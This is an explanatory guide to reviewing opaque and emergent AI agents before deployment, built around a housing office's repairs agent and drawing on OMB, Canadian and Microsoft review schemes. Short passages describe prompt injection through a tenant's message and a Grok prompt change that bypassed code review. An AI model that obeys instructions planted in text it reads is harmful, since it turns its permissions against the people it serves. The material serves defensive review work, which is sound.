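# How organisations should review opaque and emergent AI systems before deployment

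## What does it mean for an AI system to be opaque or emergent?

Organisations usually review a new computer system before putting it into use. In a conventional IT review, staff check new or changed software against written requirements, security rules, a budget and acceptance tests, then approve it or send it back. This suits a payroll system or a booking site, where someone specified in advance what the software should do and a programmer can trace a wrong result to the code behind it. Many AI systems have no complete specification, and programmers cannot trace their wrong results to particular code in the same way. The companies and public bodies that build or buy these systems still have to decide before launch whether they are fit for the job.

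Opacity and emergence make it harder to decide whether to deploy an AI system. A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot tell why it produced a given output. Its behaviour is emergent when nobody specified it or predicted it from inspecting the system's parts. The phrase "black box" often covers both, but opacity makes past outputs hard to explain, whereas emergence makes future behaviour hard to predict. A spam filter can be opaque and still behave for years exactly as its owners expect. A few simple trading programs, each fully readable, can together push prices in a direction that none of their developers foresaw.

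Suppose a housing office receives 10,000 repair requests a month and wants an AI system to read them, rank their urgency, answer tenants and book contractors. The system would run on a model bought from a supplier. It would be an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or changing records, over several steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, rates agents as riskier than systems that only produce text, because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. A clerk may notice a badly ranked request on a list, but an agent that books contractors may have already sent one to the wrong flat before anyone sees the mistake.

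### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A programmer at the housing office could write a rule that sends any request containing the word "gas" to the top of the queue, and a reviewer could read that rule. The models behind current AI systems are trained instead. Developers set up a neural network, made of layers of connected processing units, and feed it a very large number of examples. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. After enough adjustments, the network may handle gas leaks sensibly, but it contains no written rule about gas that a reviewer could read.

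*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) represents a working configuration as c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e), where k is the program code, d a snapshot of the data, f the definitions that turn raw data into inputs, θ the model's weights, p the prompt (the standing instructions in ordinary language) and e the environment in which the system runs. The behaviour users observe, B(c), depends on all six, so a reviewer who has read every line of the code has inspected only one of the components that determine it.

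### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, the reader's lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of learned models. The distinction matters to reviewers because the remedies differ greatly and one source has no remedy.

Buyers can use contracts to overcome some of a developer's secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, but a buyer can make the purchase conditional on receiving test results, a description of the training data, logs of the agent's actions and notice before the model changes. How much the buyer gets depends on its bargaining power, and a single housing office may have little.

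Organisations can address a lack of skill through staffing. Dolata and Crowston, in *Making sense of AI systems development*, studied projects in which IBM and client companies built tools on IBM's Watson platform. The clients were large firms with experienced IT departments, yet both they and IBM struggled to form reliable expectations of the technology. Dolata and Crowston observe that companies without their own specialists tend to seek outside support, often from the platform's provider. This fills the gap in a project team but works less well in a review, because the supplier then interprets its own product for the people who are supposed to judge it.

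Some opacity comes from the model itself, and neither contracts nor staffing can remove it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classifies large language models, and any other system based on neural networks, as opaque both in practice and in principle. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of ways to explain language models, reaches a similar conclusion using a distinction made by the philosopher Florian Boge. Opacity of training comes from choices about data and settings. It is often accidental, and better records reduce it. Opacity of representation comes from the way a network encodes what it has learned in its weights, and Boge calls it irreducible. For example, anyone can inspect the weights of a downloadable model, but a reader still cannot tell from them why the model ranked one tenant's leak above another's.

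"In principle" may be too strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", which leaves room for progress. This difference matters little to a housing office that has to decide this year. The office can choose a simpler system for part of the task, such as a points table for urgency, but negotiating or hiring will not get it a neural network whose workings it can understand. Whether it should still insist on an explanation is a separate question.

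### Where emergent behaviour comes from

Engineers use the word "emergence" in a more modest sense than philosophers, who have long invoked it in arguments about consciousness. *Emergence*, by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, starts from Peter Checkland's definition of emergent properties as "meaningful only when attributed to the whole, not to its parts". Flight is an example, since no single part of an aircraft flies. Designers welcome and plan for this kind of emergence. The troublesome kind, which the complexity scholar Scott Page calls strong emergence, goes unobserved until engineers simulate or test the system or, worse, until the system meets a situation in operation that nobody anticipated.

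The sense of "emergent" used for AI reviews is close to Page's. Whether a behaviour is emergent depends on what the reviewers knew and examined, so the term does not imply that the behaviour was impossible to predict. Adcock and colleagues point out that some surprises arise only because the observer had incomplete data. Better inspection can therefore reduce how much of a system's behaviour is emergent in this sense.

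Emergent behaviour can come from training. In late 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that the model kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In training that personality, a reward signal (an automatic score used to steer the model towards preferred answers) had scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. As the mentions grew under the Nerdy instruction, they also grew by nearly the same proportion without it, and some of the model's answers mentioning goblins then went into later training data. Nobody had asked for this habit, or would have predicted it in unrelated answers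 from the description of a playful, nerdy style. The goblin mentions were harmless, but researchers have seen narrow training change unrelated behaviour in more harmful ways.

Emergent behaviour also comes from combining a model with instructions, data and tools. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line hurt the agent's coding in combination with other prompt changes. Engineers found this when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The instruction looks harmless, and a reviewer who studied it apart from the model would have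 learned little about its effect.

Dolata and Crowston explain such cases by distinguishing complicated systems, which can be described through their individual parts, from complex systems, which can be described only through the interactions among their parts. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that risk in the company's own products now depends increasingly on how models, tools and permissions fit together, and that evaluations of individual models are less effective at addressing what emerges from the combination. Microsoft sells tools for governing agents, so it has an interest in making this point, but the Claude Code episode supports it.

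Behaviour also emerges from how people use a system. Suppose the housing office has a clerk confirm every ranking. In the first week the clerk reads each request. By the third month, after thousands of sensible suggestions, the clerk confirms rankings without reading the requests, so the process is in effect automatic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny automation bias, and reports only early evidence that relying on AI encourages it. Inspecting the software would not reveal this bias, because it develops in the clerk.

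### Randomness and ordinary bugs

A language model may give different answers to the same question because of randomness in how it generates text, which is easy to mistake for emergence. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so its output should be the same every time.

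A language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. The AI company Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 from left to right, but to 0.1 if the subtraction is done first. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size changes the order of the additions, and the tiny difference that results can change which of two nearly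 tied words the model picks. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but fixing it also slowed processing. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

Engineers can remove this kind of randomness, but doing so does not remove emergent behaviour. A model with the goblin habit would still mention goblins even if its outputs were perfectly repeatable.

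Variation matters more for agents because it affects their actions as well as their wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in a set of assistant and customer-service tasks, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. It scored consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that succeeds or fails in all five runs scores 1, because either way the user knows what to expect. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for every model. The housing office should expect that, given the same request, an agent might send a plumber on one run and ask for more details on the next.

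An ordinary bug, by contrast, makes code do something its programmers did not intend. Claude Code had one the same spring. To save computing costs, Anthropic wanted to delete the agent's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A coding mistake instead repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause. Once they had found it, though, they could check the code against its stated purpose and knew what a repair would look like. The code for the 25-word limit, however, had worked as intended. Users could not tell these cases apart from outside. Anthropic says the separate changes together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

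### Unintended outcomes without a fault

An unintended outcome is an effect of using the system that its owners did not aim for, whether or not the software worked as built. It can come from a bug, from emergent behaviour, or from a deliberate choice with a consequence that its makers misjudged. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking made the screen seem frozen for some users. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, and the company added notices to remind them, but most stayed on the default. The software had not malfunctioned, but users reported that the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later.

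The housing office could get a worse result from an equally sound system. Its agent ranks requests by the severity that tenants describe. Some tenants write vivid, detailed messages, while others, perhaps in a second language, write "leak kitchen". If tenants who write detailed messages move up the queue, the agent has done what its owners asked, but the repair service favours people who write well. Alenezi stresses that a configuration that was acceptable at launch can also drift out of the acceptable range because the world has changed. If the office takes over a block with a type of heating that rarely appeared in past requests, the rankings may worsen even though the system is unchanged.

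### What developers and deployers can see and change

The developer is the organisation that trains a model or builds the AI product. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use in its own work or services. In the example the supplier is a developer and the housing office is the deployer, though if the office's own staff write the agent's instructions and connect its tools, they do some of a developer's work too. The usual division looks like this:

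| Part of the system | Developer (the supplier) | Deployer (the housing office) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reward signals, weights | Sees and can change them | Usually sees little and can change nothing |
| Built-in instructions and default settings | Sees and can change them, sometimes without notice | Sees some; can adjust what the product exposes |
| The office's own instructions, tools and permissions | Sees what the office shares | Sees and can change them |
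| Tenants, staff habits, repair records, contractors | Sees almost nothing | Sees them and can change some |

OpenAI could find the source of the goblin habit because it had the reward signals and the training data. Even so, its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before it found the cause, so it added an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap. A deployer that met the same habit would have had only the stopgap. But a supplier cannot see from its own offices that a clerk has stopped reading or that tenants with little English wait longer.

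Whether a deployer buys a finished product or direct access to the model can also affect what changes after approval. Anthropic's three changes affected Claude Code and related products within about six weeks, but not customers who used the model directly through its programming interface. An organisation that had approved the finished product in February was running something different by mid-April without having decided to change it.

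The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between providers and deployers, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. "Provider" is the Act's nearest term to developer, but it also covers a body that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system under its authority, and this includes public bodies. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system counts as its provider. A housing office that presented such an agent to tenants as its own could therefore take on the provider's legal duties without being able to see how the model came to behave as it does.

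## Why do reviews built for conventional IT projects miss AI failures?

The housing office already has a procedure for approving new software, and its repairs agent would probably go through it like any other purchase. A conventional IT review usually has six steps, though their names and order differ between organisations. For a new payroll system, a manager writes a business case, which weighs the expected benefit against the cost. Analysts write the requirements, such as deducting tax at the current rates and paying staff by the 28th. In a design review, engineers check how the parts will fit together and connect to the office's other systems. Security staff look for weaknesses, and a senior official authorises the system to run on the network. In acceptance testing, payroll clerks run prepared cases and compare the results with answers they worked out beforehand. Finally, a change advisory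 board, the committee that assesses, approves and schedules changes to live systems, decides when the new system can go live and reviews any later changes.

Conventional review works for payroll software because four conditions hold. The requirements can cover nearly everything the system should do. Testers know the correct output for each input. Engineers can check the parts separately, then run a few more tests of how they connect. And the software changes only when somebody changes it, so the board has a change request to consider. Alenezi traces the conventional approach to one premise, that source code fully determines what a system does. A trained model breaks all four conditions, which affects every step of the review.

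| Step | What it relies on | What is different about the repairs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | Benefits that a manager can estimate in advance | Nobody knows how well the agent ranks this office's requests until staff try it |
| Requirements | A list that covers what the system should do | The model fills gaps in the list, and not always in the same way |
| Design review | Parts that engineers can check separately | Behaviour depends on how model, instructions, data and tools combine |
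| Security authorisation | Users and permissions that staff can list | A tenant's message can steer what the agent does with its permissions |
| Acceptance testing | A known correct output for each input | Many outputs are acceptable, and experts disagree about some |
| Change advisory board | Changes that somebody announces | The supplier can update the model without telling the office |

The first problem is the business case. A supplier can show high scores on public benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. But *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that a model with top scores may still break a particular company's rules. The housing office cannot credibly estimate how many hours it will save until it has tried the agent on its own past requests. In a conventional review, that trial comes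 several steps after the manager has secured funding.

### Requirements that leave gaps

All written requirements have gaps. When programmers find one, they ask the client or make a choice, and the choice ends up in code that a reviewer can read. A language model fills the gap only when the system runs, and may fill it differently each time. The housing office might tell its agent to rank requests by urgency and reply politely, but forget to say what should happen when a tenant with a power cut mentions a home dialysis machine. The agent will still handle that message in some way, but the review documents won't show how.

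Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions), stated ten of them in each prompt, and checked the outputs against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, and fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition. The requirement about the dialysis machine is conditional, as are many of a repairs service's safety rules.

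Asking for a longer list of requirements may not help, because in the same experiments accuracy on the stated requirements could fall by 19% as the prompts grew. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and accuracy fell most in the smaller ones, so current models may handle long prompts better. But however well a model follows instructions, a longer list still omits the requirements that nobody thought of.

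### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine the correct output for a given input. For payroll software, the tax tables are the oracle. Each combination of salary and tax code has one correct deduction, and any other figure is a failure.

Surveyors may disagree about how to handle a message to the housing office such as "Water coming through kitchen ceiling by the light, have put a bucket under it." One calls this an emergency because the water is close to the wiring. Another would send somebody the next morning, since the tenant has contained the leak. A third would first ask whether the light still works. Old records can't establish who is right, because they show what a clerk did with similar messages, and the clerk may have been wrong. The agent's reply to the tenant is even harder to mark, because hundreds of different wordings would be acceptable.

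Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe correctness in such systems as often "distributional rather than point-valued". A payroll tester compares one output with one correct answer, but the agent's tester has to judge a range of outputs over repeated runs. An acceptance test that requires exact wording will fail good replies, while one loose enough to pass every good reply may also pass one that promises a visit the agent never booked.

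Testers can work around part of the problem. Conventional tests can check outputs that have a right answer. For example, the agent must never book a contractor for a date in the past, and it must send every report of a gas smell to the emergency line. For the rest, *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recommends metamorphic testing, which checks how the outputs of several runs relate to each other instead of checking one output against a right answer. The office could describe the same leak once in clipped phrases and once in fluent paragraphs, with the same facts, and require the same rank for both. Two different ranks would show a failure even if nobody knew the correct rank. However, an agent that ranked every leak too low would still pass this test.

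A second language model could also mark the outputs. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models write test oracles or act as them. They advise asking first what could be cited to defend a verdict. If the marking model applied the office's published repair times, a reviewer can check the verdict against them. If it relied only on what it learned in training, its verdict is a second opaque judgement. Mughal and Bilal also found that researchers mostly judge such oracles by how closely they match a known oracle, and less often by whether they catch deliberately planted faults.

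Alenezi responds by changing what it means to pass. The specification becomes a set of test cases D, several measures mⱼ, and a threshold τⱼ for each measure. A configuration c, with behaviour B(c), is acceptable if every measure mⱼ(B(c), D) meets its threshold. Testers see only a sample of the behaviour, so they can accept an unacceptable configuration by mistake. Alenezi calls a test statistically sound at level δ if the probability of this mistake is at most δ, so with δ = 0.05 an unacceptable configuration would pass no more than one time in 20.

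The housing office could require, say, that its agent agree with a panel of surveyors on 95% of requests. This gives the acceptance tester something definite to check, provided the sample is large enough. The oracle problem remains, though, because the surveyors still have to agree with each other about the bucket under the light.

### Parts that pass on their own

Badagi and colleagues describe how retrieval-augmented generation can fail even when each part works. In this common design, one component searches an organisation's documents and a model writes an answer from the results. The search may return accurate pages and the model may write good sentences, yet the answer can still be invented. In the repairs service, the search could find the correct policy on boilers, and the agent could then promise a same-day visit that the policy does not offer.

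Testing the whole system helps, but testers have to look beyond the result, because an agent can reach a correct result through faulty steps. It might misread an address and still book the right plumber because the same plumber covers both streets. The test would pass, but the next misread address could send a plumber to the wrong part of town. Huo and colleagues therefore want testers to check the trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and the responses it received. Developers already inspect these records to find the cause of a failure, but they rarely turn those inspections into automated tests.

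Testers also have no accepted way to tell when they have tested an agent enough. With ordinary software, they can measure the share of the code that their tests run. That figure is of little use for an agent, because the agent may call the same few tools in thousands of different orders.

Even thorough tests can miss a fault if the system under test differs from the one people use. When a bug made Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026, two unrelated experiments at Anthropic made it hard for engineers to reproduce the problem. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the product displayed the agent's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

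### Changes that never reach the board

A change board can judge only the changes it hears about, and suppliers often did not report theirs even before AI agents were common. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), included suppliers' changes in a wider review of 23 financial firms and over one million changes made in 2019. Outside suppliers did over 30% of the firms' development work, yet most firms did not track suppliers' changes. Firms complained that suppliers often failed to announce them. Third parties were the source of 18% of all incidents that regulated firms reported to the FCA that year, and changes caused 22% of those third-party incidents.

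Suppliers have more to change in an AI system, including the model, its prompts and the documents it searches, as Zhou (2026) notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of model changes by running the same prompts on successive versions of a model. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. Across all the updates they tested, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of requirements when the prompt left them unstated, almost twice the share when it stated them. A customer that relied on the model to meet unstated requirements would have had no change request to review and no written requirement to test against.

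An organisation can also lose control of its own prompts. Anyone with access can edit one in a minute, and the edit may not feel like a software change. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports the company's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes.

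Anthropic responded to its own problems by tightening its control of prompts. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the agent less capable will also get a waiting period and a gradual rollout. A bank's change manager would recognise most of these controls, but would not expect a single sentence of English to need them.

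### How well conventional review works on its own ground

At the firms the FCA studied, 1.6% of technology changes caused an incident, and 14% of those incidents affected customers. The rate was 3.8% for major changes, which firms class as high in risk or impact and usually send to a change advisory board. Firms made nearly 68,000 major changes, which led to 2,600 incidents. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some did not reject any all year. The FCA suggests that many boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality.

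The data are correlational, so they cannot show that the boards achieve nothing. Major changes are more complex, and firms said they could not break them into smaller pieces, so they would probably fail more often under any procedure. If 7.6% of them would have failed without review, a review that halved the rate would leave the 3.8% that the FCA found. The approval rate is also ambiguous, because teams that expect hard questions may repair or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting, and the FCA gives no count of proposals that never reached the boards.

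Emergency changes, which firms hurry through a shortened approval, may not offer a better comparison. Only 1.5% of them caused a new incident, a slightly lower share than for other changes, but the FCA points out that an incident may already have been open for the fault the change was meant to fix. A new incident would then be less likely to show up in the figures.

DORA, a research programme on how teams build and release software, found no evidence that formal review by people outside the team, such as an approval board, was associated with fewer failed changes. Heavy approval procedures slowed teams down, so they released larger batches less often, which DORA linked to more failures. It recommends that colleagues review one another's changes during development, with automated tests to catch what they miss. The board would then coordinate between teams and settle trade-offs such as speed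 against business risk.

DORA's *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) describes six years of work with survey data from over 31,000 professionals, whereas the FCA collected firms' operational records. The two also seem to count failures differently. *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a summary on the software author Martin Fowler's website, gives failure rates of under 15% for the best teams and 46–60% for the weakest, many times the FCA's 1.6%. It therefore makes sense to compare the direction of the two sets of findings but not their size.

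The FCA also found that small, frequent releases were associated with fewer failures. In one result that favours formal governance, firms whose arrangements had been in place for more than a year had a lower proportion of incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms may get better with practice, or they may replace their arrangements after a bad year, in which case the failures came first. DORA's finding that teams do better when they clearly understand the approval process fits the first explanation. Overall, the evidence gives some support to a stable procedure that people know well, but none to the idea that an AI system would be safer if another committee read the same documents.

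The FCA's low incident rate is also weak evidence about the failures that matter most with AI. The FCA defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to an IT service, a reduction in the service's quality, or the failure of a component. An agent that ranks poorly written requests too low keeps running without any error message, so the office logs no incident unless somebody notices the pattern and reports it.

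### What to keep

Badagi and colleagues blame missed AI failures on a "structural mismatch" between conventional testing and AI. They argue for a new model of assurance, a subject on which their employer advises companies. Their scheme still keeps ordinary checks on predictable infrastructure as its bottom layer, so they disagree less than it seems with those who would extend existing reviews. That approach is probably better for most organisations, because AI systems contain a lot of conventional software, which often fails in conventional ways.

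In an agent, the software surrounding the model is called the harness, and it supplies the model's tools, memory and limits. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the harnesses of ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines that depend on the model's outputs, although one agent's tests ran 93%, which shows that developers can do much better. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests detected about a third of them. The researchers then built a tool to write better tests. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. The tool still misses many bugs. In a trial on 250 past bugs, its tests caught 43, while the best rival caught two.

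Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* and found a similar imbalance. Of these projects, 87.3% had conventional tests, 49.7% had evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests, and only 5.1% had tests for deliberate attacks such as prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, perhaps a tenant's message. Commercial products may differ from open-source ones, and the presence of a test file doesn't show that the tests are good. Still, a reviewer who replaced conventional testing with AI evaluations would lose a method that finds real faults and that many developers use too little.

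Five parts of the existing review should stay, with some changes:

- Security staff should go on checking the servers, accounts and code around the model, and add prompt injection to the attacks they try.
- Privacy staff still need to know which personal data the system uses and where it goes. Tenants' messages may mention illness or debt, and Zhou warns that logs can hold sensitive text for longer than the rules allow.
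- Access rights limit the damage whatever the model does, since an agent without permission to cancel bookings cannot cancel one. Reviewers should check every route to the same power. Dai and colleagues judged that in 152 of the 157 projects a control on one route might not cover another.
- Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, needs a rehearsal before launch. Firms in the FCA's workshops stressed this for ordinary software. An agent's plan must also deal with what it has already done, because restoring last week's version does not call back a plumber.
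- Records of versions and approvals should cover the prompt, the model and the data as well as the code. Alenezi notes that reproducing a system's past behaviour requires fixing every part of its configuration.

US federal agencies must decide whether to accept the risk of an AI use in addition to authorising the information system. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office known as M-25-21, states that accepting this risk "is separate from, and does not supersede" the authorisation of information systems. The memo lets agencies use existing governance bodies for the work, so they need not create new ones.

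It makes sense to keep the decisions separate because a security officer can correctly report that the repairs agent keeps intruders out and stores its data safely while it sends plumbers to the wrong tenants first. The memo encourages agencies to give the AI decision to an official who is responsible for the service's results. In the housing office, that would be the head of repairs, who may never have sat on a change board.

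## Which systems need a full review, and what are its steps?

Staff cannot give every AI tool the scrutiny that the repairs agent needs. A system needs a full review when its output largely decides what happens to people, and a mistake could injure them, cost them money, deprive them of a legal right, or do damage that staff cannot easily undo. The repairs agent meets this test because a mistake could leave a tenant without heating in January. If the housing office also wanted a tool to suggest headlines for its staff newsletter, a short checklist would be enough, because the worst that tool is likely to do is embarrass the editor.

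Organisations decide which systems need a full review by giving each proposed use a risk tier, which determines how thorough its review will be. Published schemes set different thresholds for a full review, but all depend on someone describing the proposed use accurately.

### The steps and who signs them

A full review has seven steps. Their order largely follows the rules OMB wrote for US federal agencies in M-25-21, with additions from Canada, Microsoft and Stanford University. No single scheme sets out the steps in exactly this form.

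| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The owner's description of the proposed use | A register entry covering purpose, people affected, model version, data, tools and permissions | The head of the service, as owner |
| Risk tier | The register entry | A tier, the reasons for it and the steps it requires | The owner proposes; somebody outside the project confirms |
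| Hazard analysis | The register entry and the knowledge of staff who do the work now | A list of ways the system could lead to harm, with a safeguard or a test for each | The lead analyst and the owner |
| Evaluation | The list of harms, the pass marks and the exact version due to launch | Measured failure rates, including the bad results | The test lead |
| Independent review | All the papers so far | Written objections and gaps | A reviewer who neither built the system nor gains from its launch |
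| Decision | The papers and the reviewer's comments | Launch, limited launch or refusal, with any conditions | The official who answers for the service's results |
| Return to intake | A change, an incident or a review date | An updated entry and a list of steps to repeat | The owner and the person who confirmed the tier |

Intake is mostly record-keeping, but the later steps depend on it. A reviewer learns almost nothing from an entry like "AI for repairs". A useful one would record that the agent reads 10,000 messages a month, writes to tenants without a clerk seeing the reply, and can book contractors but not cancel them.

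Hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could lead to harm, comes before evaluation, which measures how often the system shows a given behaviour. Without a list of harms, testers tend to measure whatever is easiest, such as the politeness of the agent's replies. Before testing, the office should also write down which results would stop the launch. Otherwise, staff who have waited months for the agent may decide that a poor result is good enough.

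A buyer that cannot inspect the model can still evaluate it. OMB tells agencies in this position to query the service and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor test data and get the results back. Querying the service usually gives better evidence, because a vendor that holds the test data could tune its system to that data.

Under OMB's rules, the independent reviewer works for the agency but did not help develop the system. The reviewer's comments must reach the person who will accept the risk before that person signs for the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards).

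The initial tier is provisional. While analysing hazards, staff might discover that some tenants depend on powered medical equipment, which nobody mentioned at intake. The owner should then propose a higher tier.

### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments calculate the tier with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that is mandatory for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials to make them. A team completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system enters production, to check that the answers match what the developers built. The department then publishes the final results. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024), a consultation draft, would make the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official, responsible for completing and releasing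 the assessment.

The 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. Call the risk points R and the mitigation points M. If M is at least 80% of its maximum, the current score S is 0.85 × R. Otherwise S equals R. Dividing S by 169 gives a percentage, which determines the level:

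- Level I, little to no impact: 0–25%
- Level II, moderate impact: 26–50%
- Level III, high impact: 51–75%
- Level IV, very high impact: 76–100%

Suppose the housing office's answers add up to 90 risk points and 61 mitigation points. The mitigation score is 79% of the maximum, so there is no deduction, and the office's score is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III. One more mitigation point would take the office past the 80% mark, and the deduction would lower its score to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The Government of Canada (2025) sets stricter requirements at higher levels, including more human involvement in decisions, and requires peer review for projects from Level II upwards. An owner near a boundary therefore has a reason to look for one more safeguard to claim, which is good if the safeguard is real.

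Adding up points also lets a low score in one area offset a grave risk in another. A project with the maximum points for impact and decision type, and none elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. This example is extreme, since a real project would score points in other areas too. But it shows why an organisation that copies the questionnaire should add a rule that certain harms lead to a full review whatever the total.

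The points system has advantages over a manager's judgement. Departments that give the same answers get the same level, and outsiders can read the published results and dispute them.

### Triggers in US agencies and at Microsoft

OMB uses a definition instead of a score. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

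- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive government information

One such effect is enough to make a system high-impact, even if the system is harmless in other areas. A human check does not automatically take it out of that category. OMB also lists 15 groups of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis and requests for loans and public housing. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

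For high-impact uses, the memo sets seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an AI impact assessment before deployment.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects afterwards.
4. Train and assess the people who operate the system.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
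7. Invite feedback from users and the public, and use it in decisions.

The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. It also covers the data, the possible effects on the public, costs and a schedule for reassessment. It ends with the independent reviewer's findings and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice if following it would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify each waiver annually.

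Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the Chief AI Officer must certify it and track it centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memo gives no figures for "limited", so a cautious agency should set its own limits, such as 200 tenants for six weeks.

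Canada has a stricter rule for pilots. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a pilot is in scope as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions that affect real clients, while tests on sample data are out of scope. This rule is better for the housing office because a tenant whose gas leak the agent misreads is in as much danger during a pilot as after it. The office can first run the agent on last year's requests, which also gives the manager evidence for the business case, and finish the review before any tenant depends on the result.

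Microsoft sends a proposed use to its Sensitive Uses programme if foreseeable use or misuse could have any of three effects:

- a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system prioritises access to healthcare
- significant physical or psychological injury
- a restriction or infringement of human rights, as when cameras in public spaces discourage assembly

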